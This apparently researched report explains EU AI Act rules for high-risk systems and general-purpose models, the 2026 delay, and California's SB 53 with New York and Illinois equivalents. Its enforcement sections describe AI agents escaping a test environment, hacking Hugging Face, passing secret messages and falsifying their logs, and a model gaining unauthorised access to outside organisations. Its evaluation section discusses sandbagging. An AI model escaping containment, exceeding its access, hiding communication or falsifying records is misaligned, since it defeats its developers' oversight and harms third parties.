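- **Biometrics.** The provider may check itself if it has fully applied the relevant harmonised standards. Otherwise it needs a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has designated for such checks.
- **Regulated products such as medical devices.** The provider follows the procedure in the law for that product, which often involves a notified body, and the assessment also covers the AI Act's requirements.

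The developer of the hiring program can assess its conformity without outside review. The developer examines its own quality management system and technical file, and confirms that it designed the program as the file describes. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control* reproduces these steps. The developer then signs the declaration of conformity, adds the CE mark and registers the program.

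A notified body would examine both the quality management system and the technical documentation, then continue to monitor the management system. The reasons for not requiring one are largely practical, since notified bodies with AI expertise are scarce and compulsory outside checks on every hiring tool could create a long queue. The Commission can extend outside assessment to hiring and the other self-assessed uses without a new law, taking into account how well self-assessment works and whether notified bodies have the capacity.

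If the provider later makes a "substantial modification", it must repeat the assessment, but changes it planned for in the first assessment don't count. The developer can therefore describe its spring retraining in the original file, along with the tests each new version must pass, and release those versions without a new assessment. Adding a feature that scores video interviews would require one, unless the developer had planned for that too. A vague description of future changes would be convenient for the developer, and under self-assessment nobody else would review it before the first sale.

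### Standards for the open terms

The Act uses terms such as "acceptable", "appropriate" and "technically feasible", which don't tell developers exactly what they must do. The EU usually writes legal requirements in general terms and asks the European standards bodies for the technical detail. CMS's *The first draft AI Act standard for public consultation* explains that a harmonised standard gives a presumption of conformity only once the Commission has cited it in the EU's Official Journal, and only for the requirements the standard covers. Regulators can still challenge a system that has this presumption, but they must show that it breaks the law.

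The standards are late. According to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* (2026), only the quality management standard, EN 18286, had passed its final vote by 10 July 2026, and it had not yet been published. Drafts on risk management, cybersecurity and logging were still out for public comment. The drafts on bias and data quality, which the developer of a hiring program probably needs most, were due out for comment in September.

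National authorities have tried to provide guidance until harmonised standards are available. For example, the *Quality management system guideline* from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisor, offers practical recommendations. Following them may well help a company, but it doesn't create a presumption of conformity.

The finished standards may not settle how much risk is acceptable. According to VDE, the provider still decides whether the residual risk is acceptable after working through the measures in order. A standard could set a minimum ratio of selection rates for hiring software, but choosing that figure is as much a political decision as a technical one, and the people who write standards are mostly technical experts, many of them from industry.

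### After the sale

Nobody outside the developer has to check the hiring program before sale, so monitoring it afterwards is important. The developer must collect and analyse evidence of how the program performs, following the monitoring plan in its technical file. Employers must also monitor the program and tell the developer about risks.

Under Article 73, the provider must report a serious incident to the authority of the member state where it happened. The general deadline is 15 days after the provider becomes aware of the incident, shortened to ten days for a death and two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Serious incidents include breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights, so unlawful discrimination by the hiring program could qualify. But bias in the program's scores is less obvious than a crash, and someone has to compare the results for men and women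 to detect it.

Each member state has market surveillance authorities, which can demand the technical file and the data used for training and testing. They can also get the source code if they need it to assess the system and other checks have proved insufficient. If they find that a system breaks the rules, they can order corrections or have it taken off the market. Article 82 also lets them require action on a system that complies with the Act but still presents a risk. An authority can therefore overrule a provider's view that a risk is acceptable, but only if it notices the problem.

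Bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality agencies, can also obtain documents made under the Act. Under the 2026 amendment, they ask the market surveillance authority, which must pass the documents on or get them from the company without undue delay. An equality agency that receives twenty complaints from women about the hiring program could use this process to see the developer's test reports.

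The maximum fine for breaking the high-risk rules is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, as myctrl.tools' *Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity* also states. The higher of the two applies to large companies and the lower to small and medium-sized ones. A small developer with a turnover of €20 million would therefore face a fine of at most €600,000. The fine for giving authorities false or misleading information can reach €7.5 million or 1% of turnover.

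The AI Office, rather than a national authority, supervises most systems whose provider also made the underlying general-purpose model. The hiring program's developer therefore answers to the AI Office if it built the model itself, but to its national authority if it licenses the model from another company. The 2026 amendment lets the Office inspect premises, seal records, and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover on a company that refuses to cooperate.

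### The 2026 delay

The rules for stand-alone systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, and those for systems in products from 2 August 2027. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The regulation is separate from the Digital Omnibus proposal that would change the GDPR.

In the preamble, lawmakers blame the late standards and the slow creation of national authorities, which they expected to raise compliance costs considerably. Their point is fair, because the hiring program's developer would have had to declare in August 2026 that its program was appropriately accurate and acceptably safe without a European standard defining either requirement.

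The Commission had proposed that the rules apply six or twelve months after it confirmed that the necessary standards and tools were available. Parliament and the Council preferred fixed dates, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). Companies can now plan around those dates, and delays in the standards won't automatically postpone the rules. But if the bias standard isn't ready by December 2027, the developer will have to comply without it and explain its own approach in the technical file.

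The amendment also lightens the paperwork, mostly for smaller companies:

- Small and medium-sized companies, and now also "small mid-caps", may use a simplified form for the technical file. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) defines small mid-caps as larger companies with fewer than 750 employees and either a turnover of up to €150 million or a balance sheet of up to €129 million.
- Small and medium-sized companies may simplify parts of their quality management system, which previously only the very smallest could do.
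- The Commission will no longer impose a template for the monitoring plan. It must publish guidance with a voluntary one by 2 September 2027.

The Commission also proposed to stop requiring providers to register Annex III systems that they decide aren't high-risk. According to the law firm Cooley, Parliament and the Council kept the requirement but shortened the registration form. Without registration, authorities would have had trouble finding out who had claimed the exemption.

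The delay disadvantages the people the rules are meant to protect. Someone who applies for a job in early 2027 can rely on the GDPR and discrimination law, but the developer of the program that scores the application doesn't yet have to carry out the tests or prepare the documentation that the AI Act will require.

A system already on the market when the rules begin to apply comes under them only if its design changes significantly after that date. According to the preamble, a provider that has lawfully sold one unit may go on selling others of the same type and model as long as the design stays the same. This gives a developer a reason to release its program before December 2027 and change it as little as possible afterwards, which could discourage improvements as well as risky changes. The amendment doesn't say whether retraining on a new year's job applications would count as a significant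 change of design. If it doesn't, a private employer could still be using the program in 2035 without the developer ever having had to assess it under the Act. Providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not the design changes.

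## The EU code of practice for general-purpose AI models

The developer of the hiring program may well have built it on another company's language model. The AI Act has separate rules for providers of such general-purpose models, which the 2026 delay did not affect. These rules have applied since 2 August 2025, and the AI Office has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

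Independent experts wrote a voluntary code of practice to help providers comply, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the safety chapter the clearest statement so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their most advanced models.

### Whom the rules bind

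Every provider that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market must document it and adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law. According to an encyclopedia article, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, these duties begin at 10^23 training operations. Free and open-source models are mostly exempt from the documentation duty unless they pose a "systemic risk".

A systemic risk comes specifically from the capabilities of the most advanced models, has a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread widely through the products built on them. The Act presumes such a risk in any model whose training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single calculations such as additions or multiplications). A common estimate multiplies the number of parameters (the values a model learns in training) by the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in its training data, and then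 by six. A model with 200 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens would need about 1.2 × 10^25 operations, so the presumption would apply. It wouldn't apply to a model with half as many parameters trained on the same data, but the Commission could still designate that model as posing a systemic risk if it were equally capable.

This figure is a convenient threshold because a provider can calculate it before training starts, but it is only an indirect measure of what a model can do. The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter assumed that 5 to 15 providers would have systemic-risk duties. In a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years. They urged the Commission to update the threshold, give providers a quick way to contest the presumption, and consider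 thresholds based on capability.

### What signing gives a provider, and who signed

Providers must comply with the AI Act whether or not they sign the code. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, signing gives them an accepted way to show compliance, with less paperwork and more legal certainty than other methods. Providers that don't sign must demonstrate compliance by other means (European Commission, *General FAQ*). Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. However, following the code doesn't create a presumption of conformity, so it gives providers weaker protection than a harmonised standard.

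The Commission lists 21 companies that signed all three chapters, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Many of the others are small, and their models probably fall below the systemic-risk threshold, so the safety chapter matters little to them.

Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the safety and security chapter (Reuters, *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*, 2025), so it has to show by other means that it meets the rules on transparency and copyright. Meta refused to sign any of the code, and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are not among the signatories. The US government criticised the code and accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign.

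### Identifying the risks

A signatory with a systemic-risk model first writes a safety framework describing how it will assess the model's risks and decide whether they are acceptable. The signatory must finish the framework at least two weeks before release and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days.

The provider then lists the model's systemic risks. The code requires every provider to include four:

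- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.** The model could make attacks or accidents easier to cause, or more destructive.
- **Loss of control.** People could lose the ability to direct, change or shut down the model.
- **Cyber offence.** The model could enable large, sophisticated cyberattacks.
- **Harmful manipulation.** Someone could use the model to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers.

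The provider must also look for other risks to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole, and discrimination is one of the examples it has to consider. But a provider could reasonably leave hiring bias off its final list, because much weaker models can also treat women unfairly, so the risk isn't specific to the most advanced ones. The hiring program's developer would then have to deal with that bias under the rules for high-risk systems.

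For each risk on the list, the provider writes scenarios describing how the harm might happen. A biological scenario might describe someone without laboratory training asking the model for help with each step of growing a dangerous virus. The provider uses the scenario to decide what to test, such as whether the model really helps beginners with laboratory work.

### Testing the model

The provider estimates how likely and severe each harm is. It can draw on literature, expert interviews, past incidents and forecasts, but it must also run model evaluations. These may be sets of questions, practical tasks, attempts to provoke bad behaviour ("red-teaming"), or "uplift studies", which compare what people achieve with and without the model.

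The code's rules for evaluations are stricter than anything in the NIST or ISO standards. Results must be accurate within the test, hold outside it, and be reproducible by other researchers. The provider must also try hard to bring out the model's full abilities, which is called elicitation. Testers must at least match the skill and tools of the people who might misuse the model. In the cyberattack scenario, if real attackers would connect the model to hacking software and let it run for days, typing a few questions into a chat window wouldn't be an adequate test.

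Elicitation also has to account for sandbagging, where a model recognises a test and deliberately performs badly. The evaluation team should have access to a version of the model with the fewest safeguards, since refusals can hide its capabilities. The code describes 20 business days as enough time for most evaluations.

Independent external evaluators must normally assess the model as well. They must be financially independent of the provider and have expertise in the risk they test. A provider that searches early, for example through a public call, and finds nobody qualified may proceed without them, but must account for the added uncertainty. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* describes an AI Office workshop on the qualifications and independence evaluators need. The AI Office has since sought advice on "embedded"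 evaluations, according to the Commission's *Call for participants*.

The provider can also skip outside evaluation if its model is "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model. This avoids needless evaluation of a model that is no more capable than its predecessor. However, a model released before the code's publication can serve as the reference even if it was never assessed under the code, as long as the provider knows enough about it and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable.

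### Setting the limit before release

The provider must state in its framework how it will decide whether a risk is acceptable. For the four compulsory risks, it has to define measurable tiers based mainly on what the model can do, including at least one tier that the model hasn't reached. For biological weapons, a provider's tiers might look like this (they are invented):

| Tier | What the model can do | Condition for release |
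|---|---|---|
| 1 | Explain biology at textbook level | Ordinary safeguards |
| 2 | Raise the share of beginners who complete a laboratory task by at least 10 percentage points | Filters on questions and answers, and strong protection against theft of the model |
| 3 | Help experts design a new biological weapon | No release until the provider has shown that stronger safeguards work |

Suppose a model raises the success rate by 5 percentage points in a trial with 150 beginners. That estimate alone would put the model in tier 1. But if about half of the beginners succeed without help, the margin of error is roughly 16 points either way, so the true gain could be as high as 21 points. The code requires a safety margin for this kind of uncertainty, and for the chance that users will later find better ways to use the model. A cautious provider would therefore treat the model as tier 2.

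Providers set their own risk tiers, much as companies set their own risk tolerance under the NIST and ISO standards. They must justify the tiers to the AI Office and explain any later change to the framework in a dated changelog, so the Office can see if a provider raised a limit shortly before a release. The code doesn't set a numerical limit on the risk itself.

Providers must also estimate when they will first have a model above the highest tier their models have reached so far. A company that expects to reach tier 3 in six months has a reason to start on the safeguards for that tier now.

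### Deciding and reporting

A signatory may go ahead with developing, releasing or using a model only if it has judged the systemic risks acceptable. If they aren't, it must add safeguards and assess the model again, and if necessary restrict, withdraw or recall it. Possible safeguards include removing dangerous material from the training data, training the model to refuse certain requests, and giving access only to vetted users at first. The signatory has to test whether the safeguards withstand attempts to get around them.

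The provider explains its reasoning in a Model Report, which must contain the case for accepting the risks, the conditions under which that case would fail, the evaluation results, and any available reports from outside evaluators. For each relevant evaluation, the report also includes at least five randomly chosen examples of model inputs and outputs, so that AI Office staff can check, for instance, whether a low score came from a lack of ability or from the model refusing to answer.

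The provider must normally send the report to the AI Office by the day of release. If the Office considers the provider to be acting in good faith, the provider can send the full report up to 15 business days later, as long as it sends an interim version with its reasons for going ahead. The provider does not need approval to release the model, so the Office may start reading the report when the model is already in use. The provider generally has to update the report every six months for its most capable models.

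The public sees much less, because providers publish summaries of their frameworks and reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and may remove commercially sensitive details. US state laws may require the same developers to publish more.

After release, providers must monitor the model and report serious incidents. They have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including any where a model copies its own parameters out of secure storage.

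### The model documentation form

The transparency chapter also applies to providers of ordinary general-purpose models. Its main component is a standard *Model Documentation Form*, which marks each item for the AI Office, national authorities or "downstream providers", the companies that build products on the model. Signatories don't have to fill in the form, as Crowell & Moring's *Code of Practice for General Purpose AI Models Published* points out, but they commit to recording at least the information it covers.

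| Subject | Examples | Downstream providers see it? |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Name, release date, architecture, size, types of input and output | Yes, sometimes in less detail |
| Distribution and use | Licence, acceptable uses, software and hardware needed | Yes |
| Training data | Types of data, sources, how the provider obtained them, checks for bias | In part |
| Training method | Main steps, design choices and the reasons for them | Mostly not |
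| Computing and energy | Training time, number of operations, energy used | No |

The developer of the hiring program should receive its share of this information without having to ask. If it asks for more so that it can understand the model's limits or meet its own duties under the Act, the model's provider should normally answer within 14 days, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Transparency Chapter*. For example, the developer might ask whether anyone has tested the model on CVs in Polish. The provider can still protect its trade secrets.

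The authorities receive their part of the documentation only on request. The AI Office must state the legal basis and purpose of its request, and may ask only for what is strictly necessary. A national authority investigating the hiring program must make its request through the AI Office. The code encourages providers to consider publishing some of the information. Providers must keep old versions of the documentation until ten years after the model's release.

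### Enforcement since August 2026

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission, acting through the AI Office, has been able to demand information, evaluate models itself and restrict access to the market. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The higher figure applies, so a company with a turnover of €100 billion could be fined up to €3 billion.

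A regulation in force since 10 August sets out how providers must give access to their models, how the Commission chooses independent experts, and how companies can respond before the Commission fines them. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* reproduces the regulation.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for providers of systemic-risk models, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the questions covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) reports that dozens of companies received the requests.

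In the summer of 2026, an OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both companies handed over documents voluntarily, but that the Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests. The Office asked the companies to list every case in which a model had breached containment, and to say whether the EU was affected and what they had changed since. The European Commission confirmed these requests on 25 November in *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, but announced no fine or recall. A spokesman had said in September that the Commission could recall models "in extreme cases" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

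The Commission may not have the power to act on these incidents. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) also raised this question. The Act exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market, and some lawyers argue that this covers agents that escape during a test. The Act's wording supports this argument if the model was unreleased. The code does commit OpenAI and Anthropic to managing systemic risks throughout a model's life, including before release, and an agent that hacks someone's systems does just as much harm if the model isn't on sale. But a voluntary code can't extend the law, so the Commission would probably need to link the incidents to a model already on the market, or to poor risk management that also affected released models.

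The AI Office has limited staff. Forty of its 140 employees worked on AI safety, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter had recommended 100 for the safety unit alone. Access to models has also been slow. The EU waited months for access to Anthropic's most powerful model, Euronews reported in *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026). Providers can no longer treat such access as voluntary, and the Office now has channels for complaints and whistleblowers that may alert it to problems its own staff would miss.

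### What the evaluations can show

The code's risk assessments depend on whether evaluations can measure dangerous capabilities. A model that can answer difficult written questions about viruses may not enable a beginner to grow one. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) tested this in a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from mid-2025 models made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of biology tasks.

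The trial is good evidence that a high score on a written test doesn't necessarily mean a large increase in danger. It is weaker evidence that the models didn't help at all, because a trial of this size would detect a true gain of ten percentage points only about one time in four on a task that half of unaided novices can finish. The participants were also beginners, so the result doesn't show what a trained biologist could do with the same models.

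It also concerns models that were more than a year old by the end of 2026. Uplift studies come closest to measuring the harm people worry about, but they are slow. A provider would struggle to recruit 150 volunteers, run a laboratory trial and analyse the results in the 20 business days the code considers enough for most evaluations. Most providers will therefore rely heavily on quicker tests, which provide less evidence about what happens in a laboratory.

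A model can also pass a test once and fail it the next time. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 544 questions that are easy for people, built from ones that some model had previously got wrong. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right across repeated tries and close variants of the same question. Kelly and colleagues argue that ordinary benchmarks show how well a model can perform but not how badly.

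A model's best result over repeated attempts matters most for dangerous capabilities, because a patient attacker can ask again until the model gets it right, while for safeguards the worst result matters most. If a model refuses a dangerous request 97% of the time and each attempt is independent, someone who tries 20 times has a 46% chance of getting at least one answer. The exam's figures don't apply directly here, because it didn't test refusals and visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. But a provider that reports only the average result of single attempts could make its safeguards look much stronger than they are.

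Even a sound evaluation covers only the model tested. In November 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed its higher biology threshold, which concerns novel chemical or biological weapons. It had already treated an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.5, as reaching the lower threshold, which concerns non-novel weapons (Anthropic, *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5*, 2026). In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with the judgement on Mythos 5.2 but doubted that such tests would catch a step change in advance.

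To help guard against surprises, the code says providers must forecast when they will reach the next tier, leave a safety margin and run lighter tests at chosen points during development. These measures work best when capabilities improve gradually. If a model went from tier 1 to tier 3 between two checks, its developer would discover this only once the model existed, and staff might already be using it. The code requires a full assessment before release, but the OpenAI agent that hacked Hugging Face escaped during testing.

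## Frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, gives developers more freedom than the EU code, which requires a provider to justify its risk tiers to the AI Office. Under SB 53, a large developer publishes its own rules for preventing catastrophes, and the state can sue a developer that breaks them. The law has been in force since January 2026, and New York and Illinois have passed their own versions.

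SB 53 followed SB 1047, a stricter bill that would have required yearly outside audits and a way to shut models down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. Its author, state senator Scott Wiener, returned with SB 53, which focused on transparency, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. An analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee shows that one version of SB 53 still included annual third-party audits, but the final law does not.

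### Which developers SB 53 covers

California's SB 53 (full text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. By the rule of thumb given earlier, a model with 1 trillion parameters and 20 trillion tokens of training data needs about 1.2 × 10^26 operations, so the law applies to it. Computing used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning also counts, so a model can exceed 10^26 operations after its original training run.

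Anyone who trains such a model, or starts to, is a "frontier developer". A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Most duties and all civil penalties apply only to large developers. A start-up with revenue of $50 million would still have to publish a short report on each new model and tell the state about serious incidents, but the law sets no fine if it doesn't.

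### More than 50 people or $1 billion

SB 53 deals only with "catastrophic risk". This is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
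- carry out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

An AI agent that stole $1.2 billion from a bank in one attack would qualify. A chatbot that gave 60 people dangerous medical advice in separate conversations wouldn't, because each conversation would be its own incident and bad advice isn't on the list. The law doesn't cover biased hiring software. The definition also excludes information that people could find in much the same form from a source other than an AI model.

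### What developers must publish

A large developer must write and publish a "frontier AI framework", follow it, and review it at least once a year. The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten subjects, including its thresholds for dangerous capabilities, its safeguards, its use of outside assessors, its protection of unreleased models against theft, and the risk that a model used inside the company gets around oversight. If the developer makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and the reasons for the change.

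Every frontier developer must also publish a transparency report by the day it releases a new or substantially modified model. The basic report need only give the developer's website and a way to contact the developer, along with the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. They can put all this in a system card, which many already publish with new models. Developers may remove trade secrets and security-sensitive details, but they must generally describe and justify what they removed, and must keep the original for five years.

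Models used only within the company need no transparency report. A large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets. These summaries are exempt from the state's public records law.

SB 53 requires no details about training data, computing, or how people use a company's models and with what effects. Companies disclosed least about these subjects in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, by Wan, Klyman and colleagues, which scored them out of 100 on how much they disclose. A company could therefore comply with SB 53 in full and still score badly. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, when IBM scored 95 and xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Some of the fall may come from new questions and newly included companies,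 so it doesn't prove that every company became more secretive. The index appeared before SB 53 took effect, so it can't show whether the law has helped.

### A weak framework followed perfectly

A large developer faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation if it fails to publish a required document, report an incident, or follow its own framework, or if it misleads the public about catastrophic risk. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty. The law exempts false statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable at the time, but it has no such exception for failing to follow the framework.

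A developer that keeps weak commitments can comply with the law while a far more careful rival breaks it by missing one of its own stricter commitments. Suppose the first developer's framework calls for one biology test, with 100 multiple-choice questions on viruses, and promises extra safeguards only if a model answers all 100 correctly. Its new model gets 97 right, so the developer complies by releasing it without extra safeguards, publishing the score and sending its summaries on time. The rival promises laboratory trials and two outside reviews before every release, but it breaks the law by releasing its model after only one review because the other reviewer is late.

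The attorney general could argue that the first developer's framework is so poor that it isn't a "compliant document". That argument would be hard to win, because the framework does describe a threshold and a safeguard. According to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, the bill sets no particular standards for these disclosures and only requires developers to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks. A developer's lawyers therefore have good reason to recommend modest promises in vague language.

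The American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank, compares the three state laws in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) and defends mandated transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. If a legislature had written a specific biology test into law in 2025, it might well have chosen a bad one. Publication also lets outsiders see that the first developer relies on a single quiz. They can then embarrass the developer, refuse to buy from it or lobby for a stricter law.

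The law firm Akerman compares the Illinois version to securities law, which requires companies to disclose information and leaves investors to judge it. Akerman acknowledges that the analogy is loose. It fails on who bears the risk, because someone who catches an engineered virus, unlike an investor who can decline to invest after reading a prospectus, had no say in whether the developer's test was good enough.

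SB 53's duties add to those in existing law, so a developer that follows a weak framework could still face a lawsuit under general state law.

The fines are small for the companies concerned. A $1 million fine is less than eleven minutes of revenue for a developer that takes in $50 billion a year, whereas the EU could fine the same company up to $1.5 billion. The law doesn't specify how to count violations, so a long series of breaches might cost much more than one. For most large developers, the publicity of a lawsuit probably matters more than the penalty.

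### Incident reports and the Hugging Face attack

Frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. The law recognises four kinds of incident:

1. unauthorised access to a model's parameters, or their theft or modification, that results in death or injury;
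2. harm from a catastrophic risk that has come true;
3. loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
4. a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

The fourth doesn't apply to a test designed to provoke deception.

The attack on Hugging Face in the summer of 2026 was an early test of this list. OpenAI's agents were trying to steal the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation. Mission Local reported that about 1,200 of them found a message board where agents were leaving one another secret messages, that about 700 joined the attack, and that agents falsified parts of their own activity logs. Yet Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report.

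The Institute for Law & AI ruled out the first three of the four categories, because they require death, injury or catastrophic harm, and found the fourth uncertain. Falsified logs look like deception, and the agents were taking a hacking test that wasn't designed to make them deceive anyone. But the law also requires the deception to show materially increased catastrophic risk. It gives no method for measuring the increase, so a developer that wants to avoid reporting can argue that it was small.

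The Office defended the high reporting threshold, telling Mission Local that the law isn't meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. That argument is reasonable for a stolen laptop but less persuasive for an attack by hundreds of agents that had escaped their developer's control. One purpose of incident reporting is to warn the state before a worse incident occurs, and a report would have placed very little burden on OpenAI.

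Similar break-ins involving Anthropic and Meta models didn't trigger the law either, and the companies made them public themselves. In August, OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047, asked California to strengthen SB 53 (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*).

### Enforcement in the first year

In February 2026, a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. It was the first prominent accusation under the law. OpenAI's framework calls for special safeguards on models with high cybersecurity risk, to stop them from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they can do. According to Fortune (2026), the group argued that the model had reached that risk level and that OpenAI had released it without those safeguards. OpenAI denied breaking the law. It interpreted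 its framework as requiring the safeguards only for models that can also work autonomously for long periods, which it did not think this model could do.

The dispute shows how much wording matters when a company writes the document that binds it. OpenAI's reading may be what its staff always meant, but readers of the published text couldn't be expected to know that. A court could settle the question only if the attorney general sued.

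On 16 November, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face. The caption of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, which are much older than SB 53. The complaint alleges that OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous, missed signs that agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. According to Barmann (2026), in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'*, the complaint also alleges that OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

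In a suit whose claims remain allegations, Bonta wants a court to order changes at OpenAI and make it give up profits from the practices he calls risky. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has found, and pointed to the technical reports and stronger safeguards it has produced since (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

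General laws suit this case because they can cover conduct that SB 53 barely regulates. A nuisance claim can address whether the testing was dangerous, even if OpenAI fully followed its framework. But neither side knows in advance what the law requires, since no statute specifies how securely a company must contain an AI agent.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, is also using its existing powers to investigate AI companies. In October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in a probe that began in the summer, and it reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). Axios's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026) reports that the FTC later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives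 and said that people at other AI companies had also received such demands. Anthropic said the probe could bring significant costs and force changes in how it designs models.

The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive practices. State laws like SB 53 may make this easier, because investigators can compare what a company did with the dated promises in its published framework.

Opinions differ on whether SB 53 enables California to make the same comparison. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes the law's approach as trusting companies to design their own safety practices while empowering government to verify their claims. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objects that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance,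 and that enforcement will depend on the press, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

The text of the law supports the critics. The Office of Emergency Services receives summaries and incident reports, but SB 53 gives it no power to run tests, enter a laboratory or demand the data behind a summary. The attorney general can investigate, but needs a reason to start. Singer and colleagues themselves recommend that California strengthen its capacity for evaluation and ensure that the government gets enough information on serious incidents. They see the law mainly as a way to gather evidence for later policy, a modest aim that it can't achieve if incidents like the Hugging Face attack go unreported. One of the report's writers has since joined Anthropic, and another has joined the Office of Emergency Services.

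California's SB 53 protects employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law. Large developers must give these employees an anonymous internal reporting channel and monthly updates on any investigation. An engineer outside that group who notices a falsified test has to rely on the state's general whistleblower law.

### What New York and Illinois add

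New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act became law in December 2025 and applies from 1 January 2027. The version the legislature first passed would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to sign the bill on condition that the legislature rewrite it to resemble California's law, and the rewrite removed the ban. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, reports that a requirement for outside audits was also removed after heavy industry involvement in the negotiations.

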